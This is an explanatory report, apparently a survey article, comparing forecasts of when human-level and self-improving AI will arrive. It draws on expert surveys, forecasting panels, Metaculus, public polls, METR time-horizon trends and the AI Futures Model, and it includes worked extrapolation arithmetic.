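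The most persuasive check concerns the survey's estimates of the risk of human extinction. Critics suspected that people who worry about AI were keener to take part, which would inflate those estimates. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, AI Impacts found a median estimate of 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that people with a strong interest in the subject didn't inflate the risk figure. Nobody appears to have published the same check for the survey's dates, and people who have thought little about such machines could plausibly agree with their colleagues about the danger while expecting the machines to arrive later.

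A newer problem biases the results in the other direction. AI Impacts finds respondents through papers published at certain conferences, where the companies that build the most advanced models have been publishing less. Portfolio reports that the surveyors think researchers at these companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 results. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. If researchers have kept revising their forecasts at roughly the rate they did from 2022 to 2024, they would now give a date earlier than 2042.

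Even a perfect sample would only show what researchers believe. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and AI Impacts says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. It still defends surveying researchers, because governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

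### What happens after human-level AI

HLMI is not an intelligence explosion, and AI Impacts asks about the explosion separately. It asked one group of respondents how likely Good's argument was to be broadly correct, in the version that predicts a more than tenfold speed-up in technological progress within five years. These are the 299 answers from 2023:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
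|---|---|
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 23% |

The median answer was "about even chance", but respondents disagreed widely. A small group were nearly sure that the argument works, and the rest were spread almost evenly over the other options. More respondents thought the argument unlikely to work (47%) than likely (29%).

Two other groups answered questions that assumed HLMI already existed. One group gave a median chance of 20% that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and 80% that it would do so within thirty. The other group gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years, and 60% within thirty. The typical respondent thus expects machines to go far beyond human ability, but over decades. Ten years earlier, Müller and Bostrom's respondents similarly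 expected superintelligence to follow HLMI in less than thirty years.

These opinions have hardly changed. All the medians in 2022 and 2023 matched those from 2016, except that the chance of vastly superhuman machines within thirty years had risen from 50% to 60%. Over the same period, researchers brought their forecasts of HLMI forward by more than a decade without becoming much more confident that runaway progress would follow.

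Two of the three questions cover only the period after HLMI, when machines can already do everything, which limits what the answers can show about self-improving AI. Many of today's forecasters expect AI to automate AI research first and to reach HLMI as a result. They would expect most of the acceleration to come before HLMI, so both they and sceptics might give a low chance of a further tenfold speed-up afterwards.

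### Asking about self-improvement directly

AI Impacts asks when "AI researcher" will be a fully automatable job, which is its closest question to when AI research will be automated. Of the four jobs on its list, this was the only one whose forecast date moved earlier between the 2016 and 2023 surveys. Respondents also skipped this question more often than any other, though 90% of those who saw it answered. Some of the shorter tasks in the survey are part of an AI researcher's job. In 2023, the combined forecast was at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to fine-tune a language model by itself by 2028.

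In 2024 the research group Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers about automating their own work. Most expected engineering, such as writing and debugging code, to be automated first, and they disagreed about how quickly the rest would follow. Eight people are too few to represent the field, but the order they predicted matches the ladder that Toner and colleagues drew up after their workshop the next year.

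Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers broadly agreed that AI systems would get better at coding and mathematics and gradually turn from assistants into developers that work alone. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the companies.

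This divide has several possible explanations. Company researchers may know more, since they work with models before anyone else sees them. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies and governments to keep the systems that are best at coding and research increasingly to themselves, which would widen that advantage. But people who expect explosive growth also have more reason to join a company that is trying to bring it about, and people whose employer's value depends on fast progress have a reason to believe in it. Outsiders should move towards the companies' view if the first explanation is right and discount it if either of the others is, but an interview study can't separate these explanations.

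If company researchers expect faster progress and are missing from AI Impacts' sample, its 2042 date is later than it would be for the profession as a whole. Nobody has yet surveyed company researchers in a way that would show by how much. Those who speak publicly are volunteers. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes a 2026 series of filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers found them through their own contacts and admit that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

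In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled researchers on when recursive self-improvement would arrive. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article on the poll, reports that 26.2% of 103 researchers said it already exists and another 21.4% expected it within two years. A further 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 2.9% said it would never happen. Almost half therefore placed it in 2028 or earlier, well before the HLMI date from AI Impacts.

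The sample is small, and it isn't clear how Cybernews chose it. Even a random sample of 103 would give the 26.2% a margin of error of about eight or nine percentage points. But the definition matters more than the sample. Cybernews described recursive self-improvement as a system that helps create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with reduced human intervention. A researcher whose AI assistant writes much of the code for the next model could reasonably say that this has already happened, and just as reasonably say that it hasn't under Anthropic's definition, which allows no human help.

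## What do forecasting panels and the public expect?

Panels and prediction platforms collect dates from people who forecast regularly, but their dates for general AI are nearly two decades apart. Experts on one large panel gave a median of 2050, assuming it arrives this century, while users of the platform Metaculus gave 2032. The two groups answered questions about different events, which probably explains most of the gap. Surveys of the American public have produced dates both earlier and later than those of experts, and some answers look like guesses made on the spot.

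### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in mid-2025 and sends its members new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. Of these, 119 work on AI policy and 68 are economists, so more than half study the effects of AI instead of building it. Most of the others are computer scientists or work in the AI industry. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

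Panellists explain their forecasts in writing, which makes it harder to answer without thinking. The institute can also ask the same people the same question again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that repeating questions could help separate real changes of mind from noise and identify which experts respond best to new evidence.

The first question that panellists answered again was how much AI will matter by 2040. They used a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These net changes are small. Of the people who answered both times, 15% moved up by more than one level, 11% moved down by more than one, and the rest stayed within one level of their first answer.

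### A median of 2050, with conditions

In its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panellists to predict when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as an AI system on sale to customers that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by 2025 standards. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

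In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of it happening before 2100, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

Multiplying each conditional figure by 80% puts the experts' overall chance of AGI at about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% in about 2057 rather than 2050, which makes the lead time about 31 years instead of 24. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

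Like the HLMI date, this one is a poor guide to when self-improving AI will arrive, especially because a model that a company used only for its own research wouldn't count as AGI. The panel would also have to agree that AGI had arrived. If a qualifying system came out in 2045 but most panellists took three years to accept that it qualified, the date would be 2048.

The median also doesn't show how widely the forecasts vary. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all the questions in LEAP's early surveys, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's uncertainty about their own answer. Experts would therefore still give wide ranges even if they agreed with one another.

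### What the panels expect from AI research

LEAP's fourth survey, in late 2025, covered AI research and development. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the survey aimed to collect forecasts about whether AI that improves AI could cause an explosion in capabilities. The published highlights don't include a forecast of when AI research will be automated, but they do include forecasts of things that might accompany it.

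The median expert expected the top AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030, or about 7% a year. A company whose AI could replace most of its researchers would need far fewer people, so its value per employee should rise much faster than that. The forecast suggests that the median expert didn't expect such a change by 2030, although investors may already have priced in some chance of it. The median expert also expected AI to take until the end of 2030 to score 33% on a test of hard programming problems, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score after the survey closed.

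In a smaller study, METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly about acceleration. They questioned eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The main question was whether AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029, meaning that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

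The study measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. A panel of experts would judge how the models compare, because no single test covers both weak and very strong models.

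The median expert gave the threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. When both groups assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. METR concluded that seeing how AI does on such projects would settle most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration.

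That conclusion relies heavily on 18 people's answers. Taken literally, the experts' figures imply that finding out AI could beat researchers at month-long projects should hardly change anyone's view of whether AI will speed up research. The median of eight answers is more likely just a crude measure, and METR itself calls some of the combined figures fragile. The experts' forecasts changed more when they were asked to assume that a panel of specialists agreed AI could replace human researchers. In that case they thought the acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

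The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about what would follow. For each of four extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving in a single year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The groups still disagreed when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on that and expected physical limits and human intervention to slow its effects.

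LEAP's experts also seem to expect a long delay between AI that is very good at software and AI that is good at everything. In the eighth survey, they forecast a METR time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks of at least eight hours. The same panel's conditional median for AGI is twenty years later.

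The experts also don't expect rapid AI progress to transform the economy quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers LEAP's tenth survey, from June and July 2026, in which panellists had to assume different rates of AI progress up to 2030. Even with rapid progress, the median expert expected rich economies to be growing by only 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. But the median expert also saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%.

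### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, revise them as often as they like and earn points for accuracy. Most of the "Metaculus dates" people quote come from two of its questions. Both require a single AI system to pass four tests. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* gives an early wording of the easier question, which is now called "weakly general AI".

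| Type of test | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and language | Score at least 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad set of exam questions |
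| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT maths exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve at least 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from its instructions |

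According to the easier question, a typical college-educated person could pass all four of its tests. Some of the conditions have little to do with ability. Companies train their models on huge amounts of internet text, so a model could be excellent at mathematics and still fail because that text included too many SAT exams. The forecast therefore depends partly on whether anyone chooses to build and test a system that meets the rules. A developer can also settle the question with a credible statement that its system would pass. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it.

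In mid-2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 2 May 2027. By June 2026 it had moved to 23 June 2028, so the expected date was still roughly two years away.

The forecast for the harder question moved further. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 in early 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reports that by March 2026 the median had moved back nearly two and a half years, to September 2032.

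The median forecast moved later, but most of this change could come from the passing of time rather than from forecasters becoming more pessimistic about AI. In early 2025, forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, about 16% of it fell before March 2026, and general AI had not arrived by then. Half of the remaining 84% is 42%, so the new median is the date at which the old forecast reached 16% + 42% = 58%. That date is in late 2032, almost exactly where the median ended up. Forecasters may have seen about as much progress as they expected, or good and bad news may have cancelled out.

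The same calculation for weakly general AI gives a median in 2029. The actual median moved only to June 2028, so forecasters on that question apparently saw some reason to expect it sooner. Both calculations are rough, because the group of Metaculus users making forecasts changes over time and the quartiles describe only part of each forecast.

### Why Metaculus and LEAP differ

Metaculus's date for general AI is about 18 years earlier than the LEAP experts' conditional median and about 25 years earlier than the date by which they would give AGI a 50% chance. Metaculus's definition is stricter in one respect, because it requires the system to control a robot, while LEAP's leaves out physical work. If that were the main difference, Metaculus's date should be the later one.

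The rest of LEAP's definition is much harder to satisfy than Metaculus's criteria. A system could meet Metaculus's criteria in one demonstration, at any cost, by passing four tests chosen in advance. LEAP requires a system that is on sale at a limited price and outperforms strong professionals in every office job, including jobs that have no test. A forecaster could therefore expect AI to pass Metaculus's tests in 2032 and satisfy LEAP's panel in 2050 without contradiction.

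The people making the forecasts also differ. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and those who expect AI soon may be more interested in questions about it. The Forecasting Research Institute chose LEAP's experts. Regular practice at forecasting can't fully explain the gap between the Metaculus and LEAP forecasts, since LEAP's superforecasters also forecast regularly and their median is only three years earlier than the experts'. Measuring how much the choice of people matters would require asking both groups the same question.

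### Does the public expect AI sooner?

The best-known early poll suggested that the public expects advanced AI sooner than researchers do. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) reports a 2018 YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked them about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person at each task. The median respondent gave a 54% chance of such machines by 2028. AI researchers surveyed two years earlier had put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2061.

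Part of that gap comes from the definitions, because HLMI is the harder milestone. The form of the question may also matter. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea, and someone who answers that way will seem to expect the event by whichever year the pollster names. The 54% figure for 2028 could therefore combine some real forecasts with many answers that meant "I don't know."

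In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey of Americans, the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years. Sentience means having feelings or experiences, which is different from being able to do a job or improve an AI system, so this forecast can't be compared with a date for AGI. People who study sentience have no agreed test for it in machines, and respondents had to decide for themselves what would count.

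LEAP's public sample gives a better comparison because its members answer the same questions as the experts. They expect slower progress on software tasks. Their median date for a model that succeeds 80% of the time on eight-hour tasks was 2037, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2028 for the superforecasters. They also expect AI to matter less by 2040, with an average of 7.25 on the ten-level scale.

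On other questions the public expects change as soon as the experts do, or slightly sooner. LEAP asked when three companies with at most five full-time employees each would be worth $10 billion or more. The median date was 2031 for the public, 2032 for the experts and 2033 for the superforecasters. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a separate survey of 401 members of the public, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters about three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The public and the AI experts leaned more towards rapid progress than the superforecasters did.

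The choice of scenarios can affect such answers. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post about a similar question on LEAP, argues that the question's baseline scenario was already more optimistic than panellists would probably have forecast if asked differently. People offered a set of ambitious futures may choose the least ambitious one and so appear to expect more than they do. This affects experts too, but people who have never thought about the subject have less to compare the scenarios with.

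News coverage could also lead the public to give earlier dates, since the predictions it reports often come from AI company leaders. This effect doesn't explain why LEAP's public sample gave a date as late as 2037.

### Considered forecasts and quick answers

If someone has thought a forecast through, it should be consistent with their other forecasts. LEAP's questions about the METR time horizon allow a rough check of this, because panellists also predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the public's median forecast was 3 hours, which is one doubling in about eight months. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 more doublings, but the public's median date for reaching 8 hours was 2037, so as a group they expected those doublings to take about a decade.

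The superforecasters' answers were more consistent than the public's. They expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2028, so progress would slow down but not nearly stop. The experts were in between, with 3.4 hours followed by 8 hours in 2030. The public's answers suggest that many people treated "how long by December?" and "when will it reach eight hours?" as unrelated questions, but the two medians may have come from different people, so they don't prove that any one person gave contradictory answers.

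This happened in a sample that should be better than most at answering such questions. LEAP recruited its public panel largely from especially engaged participants in earlier research, then weighted their answers to match the US population. Weighting can correct the mix of ages or incomes, but we still don't know what less engaged people would have said. Respondents to an ordinary poll have probably spent less time on the question, so their dates are better evidence of how they react to its wording than of when AI will arrive.

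Consistent answers can still be wrong. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress the most.

In the table, the lead times of LEAP's experts range from 4 to 24 years depending on the event, while the three LEAP groups that forecast the same software milestone differ by at most 9 years. Only the AI researchers' forecast for HLMI has a lead time of 15 to 20 years.

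| Group and date of survey | Event | Median date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2028 | 2 years |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Same | 2030 | 4 years |
| LEAP public sample, spring 2026 | Same | 2037 | 11 years |
| Metaculus users, June 2026 | Weakly general AI | June 2028 | 2 years |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | First general AI system | September 2032 | 6.5 years |
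| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100 | 2047 | 21 years |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Same | 2050 | 24 years |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 | 18 years |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Full automation of labour | 2098 | 74 years |
| US adults, 2018 | Machines do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person | By 2028 (54% chance) | Up to 10 years |
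| US adults, 2023 | Sentient AI | 2028 | 5 years |

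## How do forecasters turn a trend into a date?

Forecasters who extrapolate trends usually choose something that has grown steadily, such as computing power, estimate how much of it the AI in question would need, and calculate when the trend will reach that level. The level is always partly a guess, but the assumed growth rate often matters more. With the measure forecasters now rely on most, the trend reaches the same level in mid-2028 or in summer 2031, depending on which published growth rate they use.

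### Starting from the brain

The best-known forecast based on computing power is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train advanced AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) contrasts this with earlier forecasts by people such as Moravec and Kurzweil, who asked when a computer would perform as many operations per second as a brain. Cotra then projected how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) a developer could afford each year. Her forecast date was when a developer could afford the amount needed for training.

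Cotra's report forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, and gave a median date of 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040, partly because she now had a less demanding milestone in mind.

Suppose advanced AI needs a million times as much effective compute as today's largest system used, and the amount developers can afford quadruples every year. The wait is then ln(1,000,000)/ln 4, or about 10 years. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher, the wait grows by only about five years. But if the affordable amount only doubles each year, the original requirement takes about 20 years to reach. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about how much compute is needed and still get a reasonable date, as long as the growth rate is right.

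Tom Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model kept Cotra's way of setting the requirement and added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. It originally gave 2040 for AGI, but computing power and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had assumed. With newer data, the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The AI Futures Project thinks brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record, but most of the predicted dates are still in the future. One that has passed, Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI by 2010, was wrong.

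### The length of task an AI can complete

AI systems can now do enough useful work that forecasters can extrapolate their abilities directly. The most widely used measure is the METR time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

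METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded, using the geometric mean to limit the influence of one very slow attempt. Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no human times. The professionals had no background knowledge of the projects, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner.

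Each AI system then attempts every task about eight times. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the time *t* that the task takes a person:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The number *β* sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. To find the 80% time horizon, set *p* to 0.8 and solve for *t*:

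*t* = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours and a *β* of 0.86 has an 80% time horizon of one hour. It would still complete about 12% of 50-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

These times measure how difficult a task is, and an AI that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the results, also explains why a series of short tasks doesn't count as a long one. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system in which every repair exposes a new fault.

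### Three doubling times

The 50% time horizon of the best models grew roughly exponentially from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported new estimates from an expanded set of 228 tasks. The table compares the doubling times from this set and the earlier one.

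| Models released | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time falls from 196 days to 89 mainly because recent progress has been faster than the average since 2019. The expanded task set also made the trend steeper, because it lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The two columns agree in the row for all models since 2019 partly because METR hadn't retested the oldest models, so both columns use their original results.

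The 89-day figure also predates a March 2026 correction, in which METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the 50% time horizons of recent models. The fix lowered those horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20% reduction is about a third of one doubling, so over two years it would lengthen the doubling time by only a few days.

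Many forecasters now use a doubling time of about four months. This is close to the trend since 2023, which Poleg's *Old/New* puts at about 129 days, based on METR's results up to April 2026. The 89-day trend depends on few models, and METR published no confidence interval for it. The choice matters because time horizons grow 3.4-fold a year if they double every 207 days, eightfold if every four months, and 17-fold if every 89 days.

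Knowing what caused the fast growth helps forecasters judge how long it will last. From 2024, AI companies greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They could increase it quickly because it had used only a small part of their computing power. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post, predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of that power. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project also expected a slowdown when he published his forecast in December 2025, but the models released over the next few months stayed on the faster trend.

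### From three hours to a work-year

An extrapolation needs a starting value, a target and a doubling time. The wait is

doubling time × log₂(target / current value)

The Forecasting Research Institute gives an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model evaluated in March 2026. A forecaster could start from that value and assume that an automated coder must succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a work-year of 2,000 hours. That target is 645 times the current value, or 9.3 doublings away. If time horizons double every four months, reaching it would take 37 months, until spring 2029.

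The table repeats the calculation for other targets and doubling times, counting from the middle of March 2026.

| Target at 80% success | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 5.8 | August 2027 | February 2028 | July 2029 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2028 | April 2029 | August 2031 |
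| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | November 2028 | November 2029 | July 2032 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 12.7 | April 2029 | June 2030 | August 2033 |

Raising the target from one work-year to three adds 1.6 doublings, which delays the date by five months on the fastest trend and eleven on the slowest. Switching from the fastest trend to the slowest delays the date for the one-work-year target by more than three years. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore matters more than uncertainty about the target.

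Errors in the starting value matter even less. If the true 80% time horizon of Mythos Preview were half the measured value, every date in the table would move later by one doubling time. This is reassuring, because the measurements are rough. Most individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's "true" length, and fitting a different reasonable curve can double a recent model's 80% time horizon. In one test, METR changed the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, to count every task under 15 minutes as a success. This raised its 80% time horizon from about one hour to more than two, but lowered its 50% time horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the new curve was steeper.

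The choice of tasks can make a bigger difference. METR (2026) reports that time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. If both improved on the four-month trend, this kind of computer use would reach any given target about two years after software tasks. Choosing other tasks can make the date earlier. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It put the 90% time horizon at only hours or days. Someone who uses those tasks as the standard could say that AI has almost reached the one-year target, while agreeing with other forecasters about what any AI system can do.

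### Beyond the longest tasks

METR has warned on its tracker since 8 May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of those tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and only 31 take eight hours or more. METR has human completion times for just five of the 31 and relies on estimates for the rest.

The work-year target is 125 times longer than the 16-hour limit. Getting from 3.1 hours to 16 takes only 2.4 doublings, so METR can check about a quarter of the extrapolation with its current tasks. At four months per doubling, the best 80% time horizon would pass the limit around the end of 2026. Forecasters would have to assume that the trend continues for the remaining seven doublings.

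METR is adding longer tasks, but their cost rises with their length. Timing one person on a 2,000-hour task would take a year, and that person might fail. Kokotajlo worries that METR will have more or less stopped measuring time horizons by 2027, just when forecasters would most want to know whether growth was speeding up.

As a rule of thumb, the AI Futures Project suggests expecting a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In March 2026, forecasters could therefore reasonably extend the trend since 2019 to about 2033, which covers nearly every date in the table. The faster trend began only in 2024, so they could extend it to about mid-2028, which is just long enough to reach one work-year but not the higher targets.

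### The AI Futures Model

A straight extrapolation assumes that whatever drove past growth will keep driving it at the same pace. The AI Futures Model replaces that assumption with a simulation of an AI company. The forecaster estimates how fast the company's computing power and research staff will grow, and the simulation uses those estimates to calculate how quickly the company's algorithms will improve. Computing power and algorithms together determine the effective compute behind each new AI system.

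The modellers then use METR's results to estimate how much extra effective compute each doubling of the time horizon takes, and they choose the time horizon that an automated coder would need. From these, they calculate the effective compute required for an automated coder, and the simulation projects when the company will have that much. They run the simulation many times with different input values to get a range of dates.

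Three things can make progress depart from a straight-line trend. Growth in computing power, staff and money may slow, which would delay the automated coder. The other two would make it arrive sooner.

In the simulation, better AI makes the company's programmers more productive, so algorithms improve faster, which makes the next AI better still. This feedback is limited because faster programmers soon run short of computing power for their experiments, and because each improvement is harder to find than the last. An earlier version of the model, published with *AI 2027*, left out those diminishing returns and overestimated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Correcting that overestimate moved the forecast about two years later, and other changes brought the total shift to between three and five years. These revisions to the model changed the group's views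 more than new evidence about AI did.

After the automated coder arrives, the model tracks AI's research taste until it matches that of the best human researcher. Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. With the group's median settings and no help from extra computing power or better coding, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling is quicker than the last. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander calls recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his forecast. He writes that nobody knows what happens to progress when there is far more talent than computing power to use it on.

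The trend in the time horizon itself could also bend. The modellers expect each doubling to take less effective compute than the last, even without help from AI research. They argue that an AI that could do everything people can do, on tasks of any length, would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI arrives, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential.

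A simplified example shows how strong this effect is. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time. All the doublings, however many there are, would then be over within

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The 9.3 doublings to a work-year would take 25 months instead of 37, and tripling the target would add about two months instead of six. The higher the forecaster sets the target, the more the forecast date depends on this assumption. In December 2025 Kokotajlo reported that assuming purely exponential growth, with his other settings unchanged, would make his model's date for an automated coder five years later, in 2034.

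The evidence that time horizons will grow faster than exponentially is weaker than the theoretical argument for it. When METR compared possible trends for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted the results much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Kokotajlo leans against reading the acceleration since 2024 as the start of such a curve. Progress on other benchmarks sped up at the same time, including some where there is no reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth, and the expansion of reinforcement learning would explain all of these accelerations. Even if the time horizon eventually becomes infinite, growth could stay exponential until well after AI takes over coding.

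### The April 2026 update

The AI Futures Project's forecast changes in April 2026 show how sensitive the dates are. The group switched to METR's expanded tasks and added results for newly tested models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

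A straight extrapolation gives a rough idea of how much each change contributed. A three-year requirement is 12 doublings from 1.5 hours, the record when the LEAP panel was surveyed that spring. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by 18 months, and cutting the requirement to one year brings it forward by six more. The total is larger than the actual shift of about a year and a half because the full model includes other effects, but the faster doubling time clearly matters most. Lifland's forecast supports this, since his median moved about as far as Kokotajlo's even though the update mentions no change to his requirement.

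Both forecasters adjust the model's result before publishing a date. In December 2025 the model gave a median of late 2030 with Lifland's settings, but he published mid-2032. He added the time mainly to allow for mistakes he might not have noticed and for the possibility that companies would run short of useful training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the earlier model's result, and was glad he had when the corrections moved that model's dates later.

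### Coding speed and revenue

The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, added two methods that depend less on time horizons. The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier, and it said it felt somewhat more confident in them.

One method is to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he would prefer this to extrapolating time horizons if good measurements of uplift existed for every six months. Forecasters could then estimate when AI would make every engineer ten times as productive. Uplift is closer to what they want to predict because it describes real work at AI companies instead of test tasks. But they would still have to guess how good AI's research taste would be by then.

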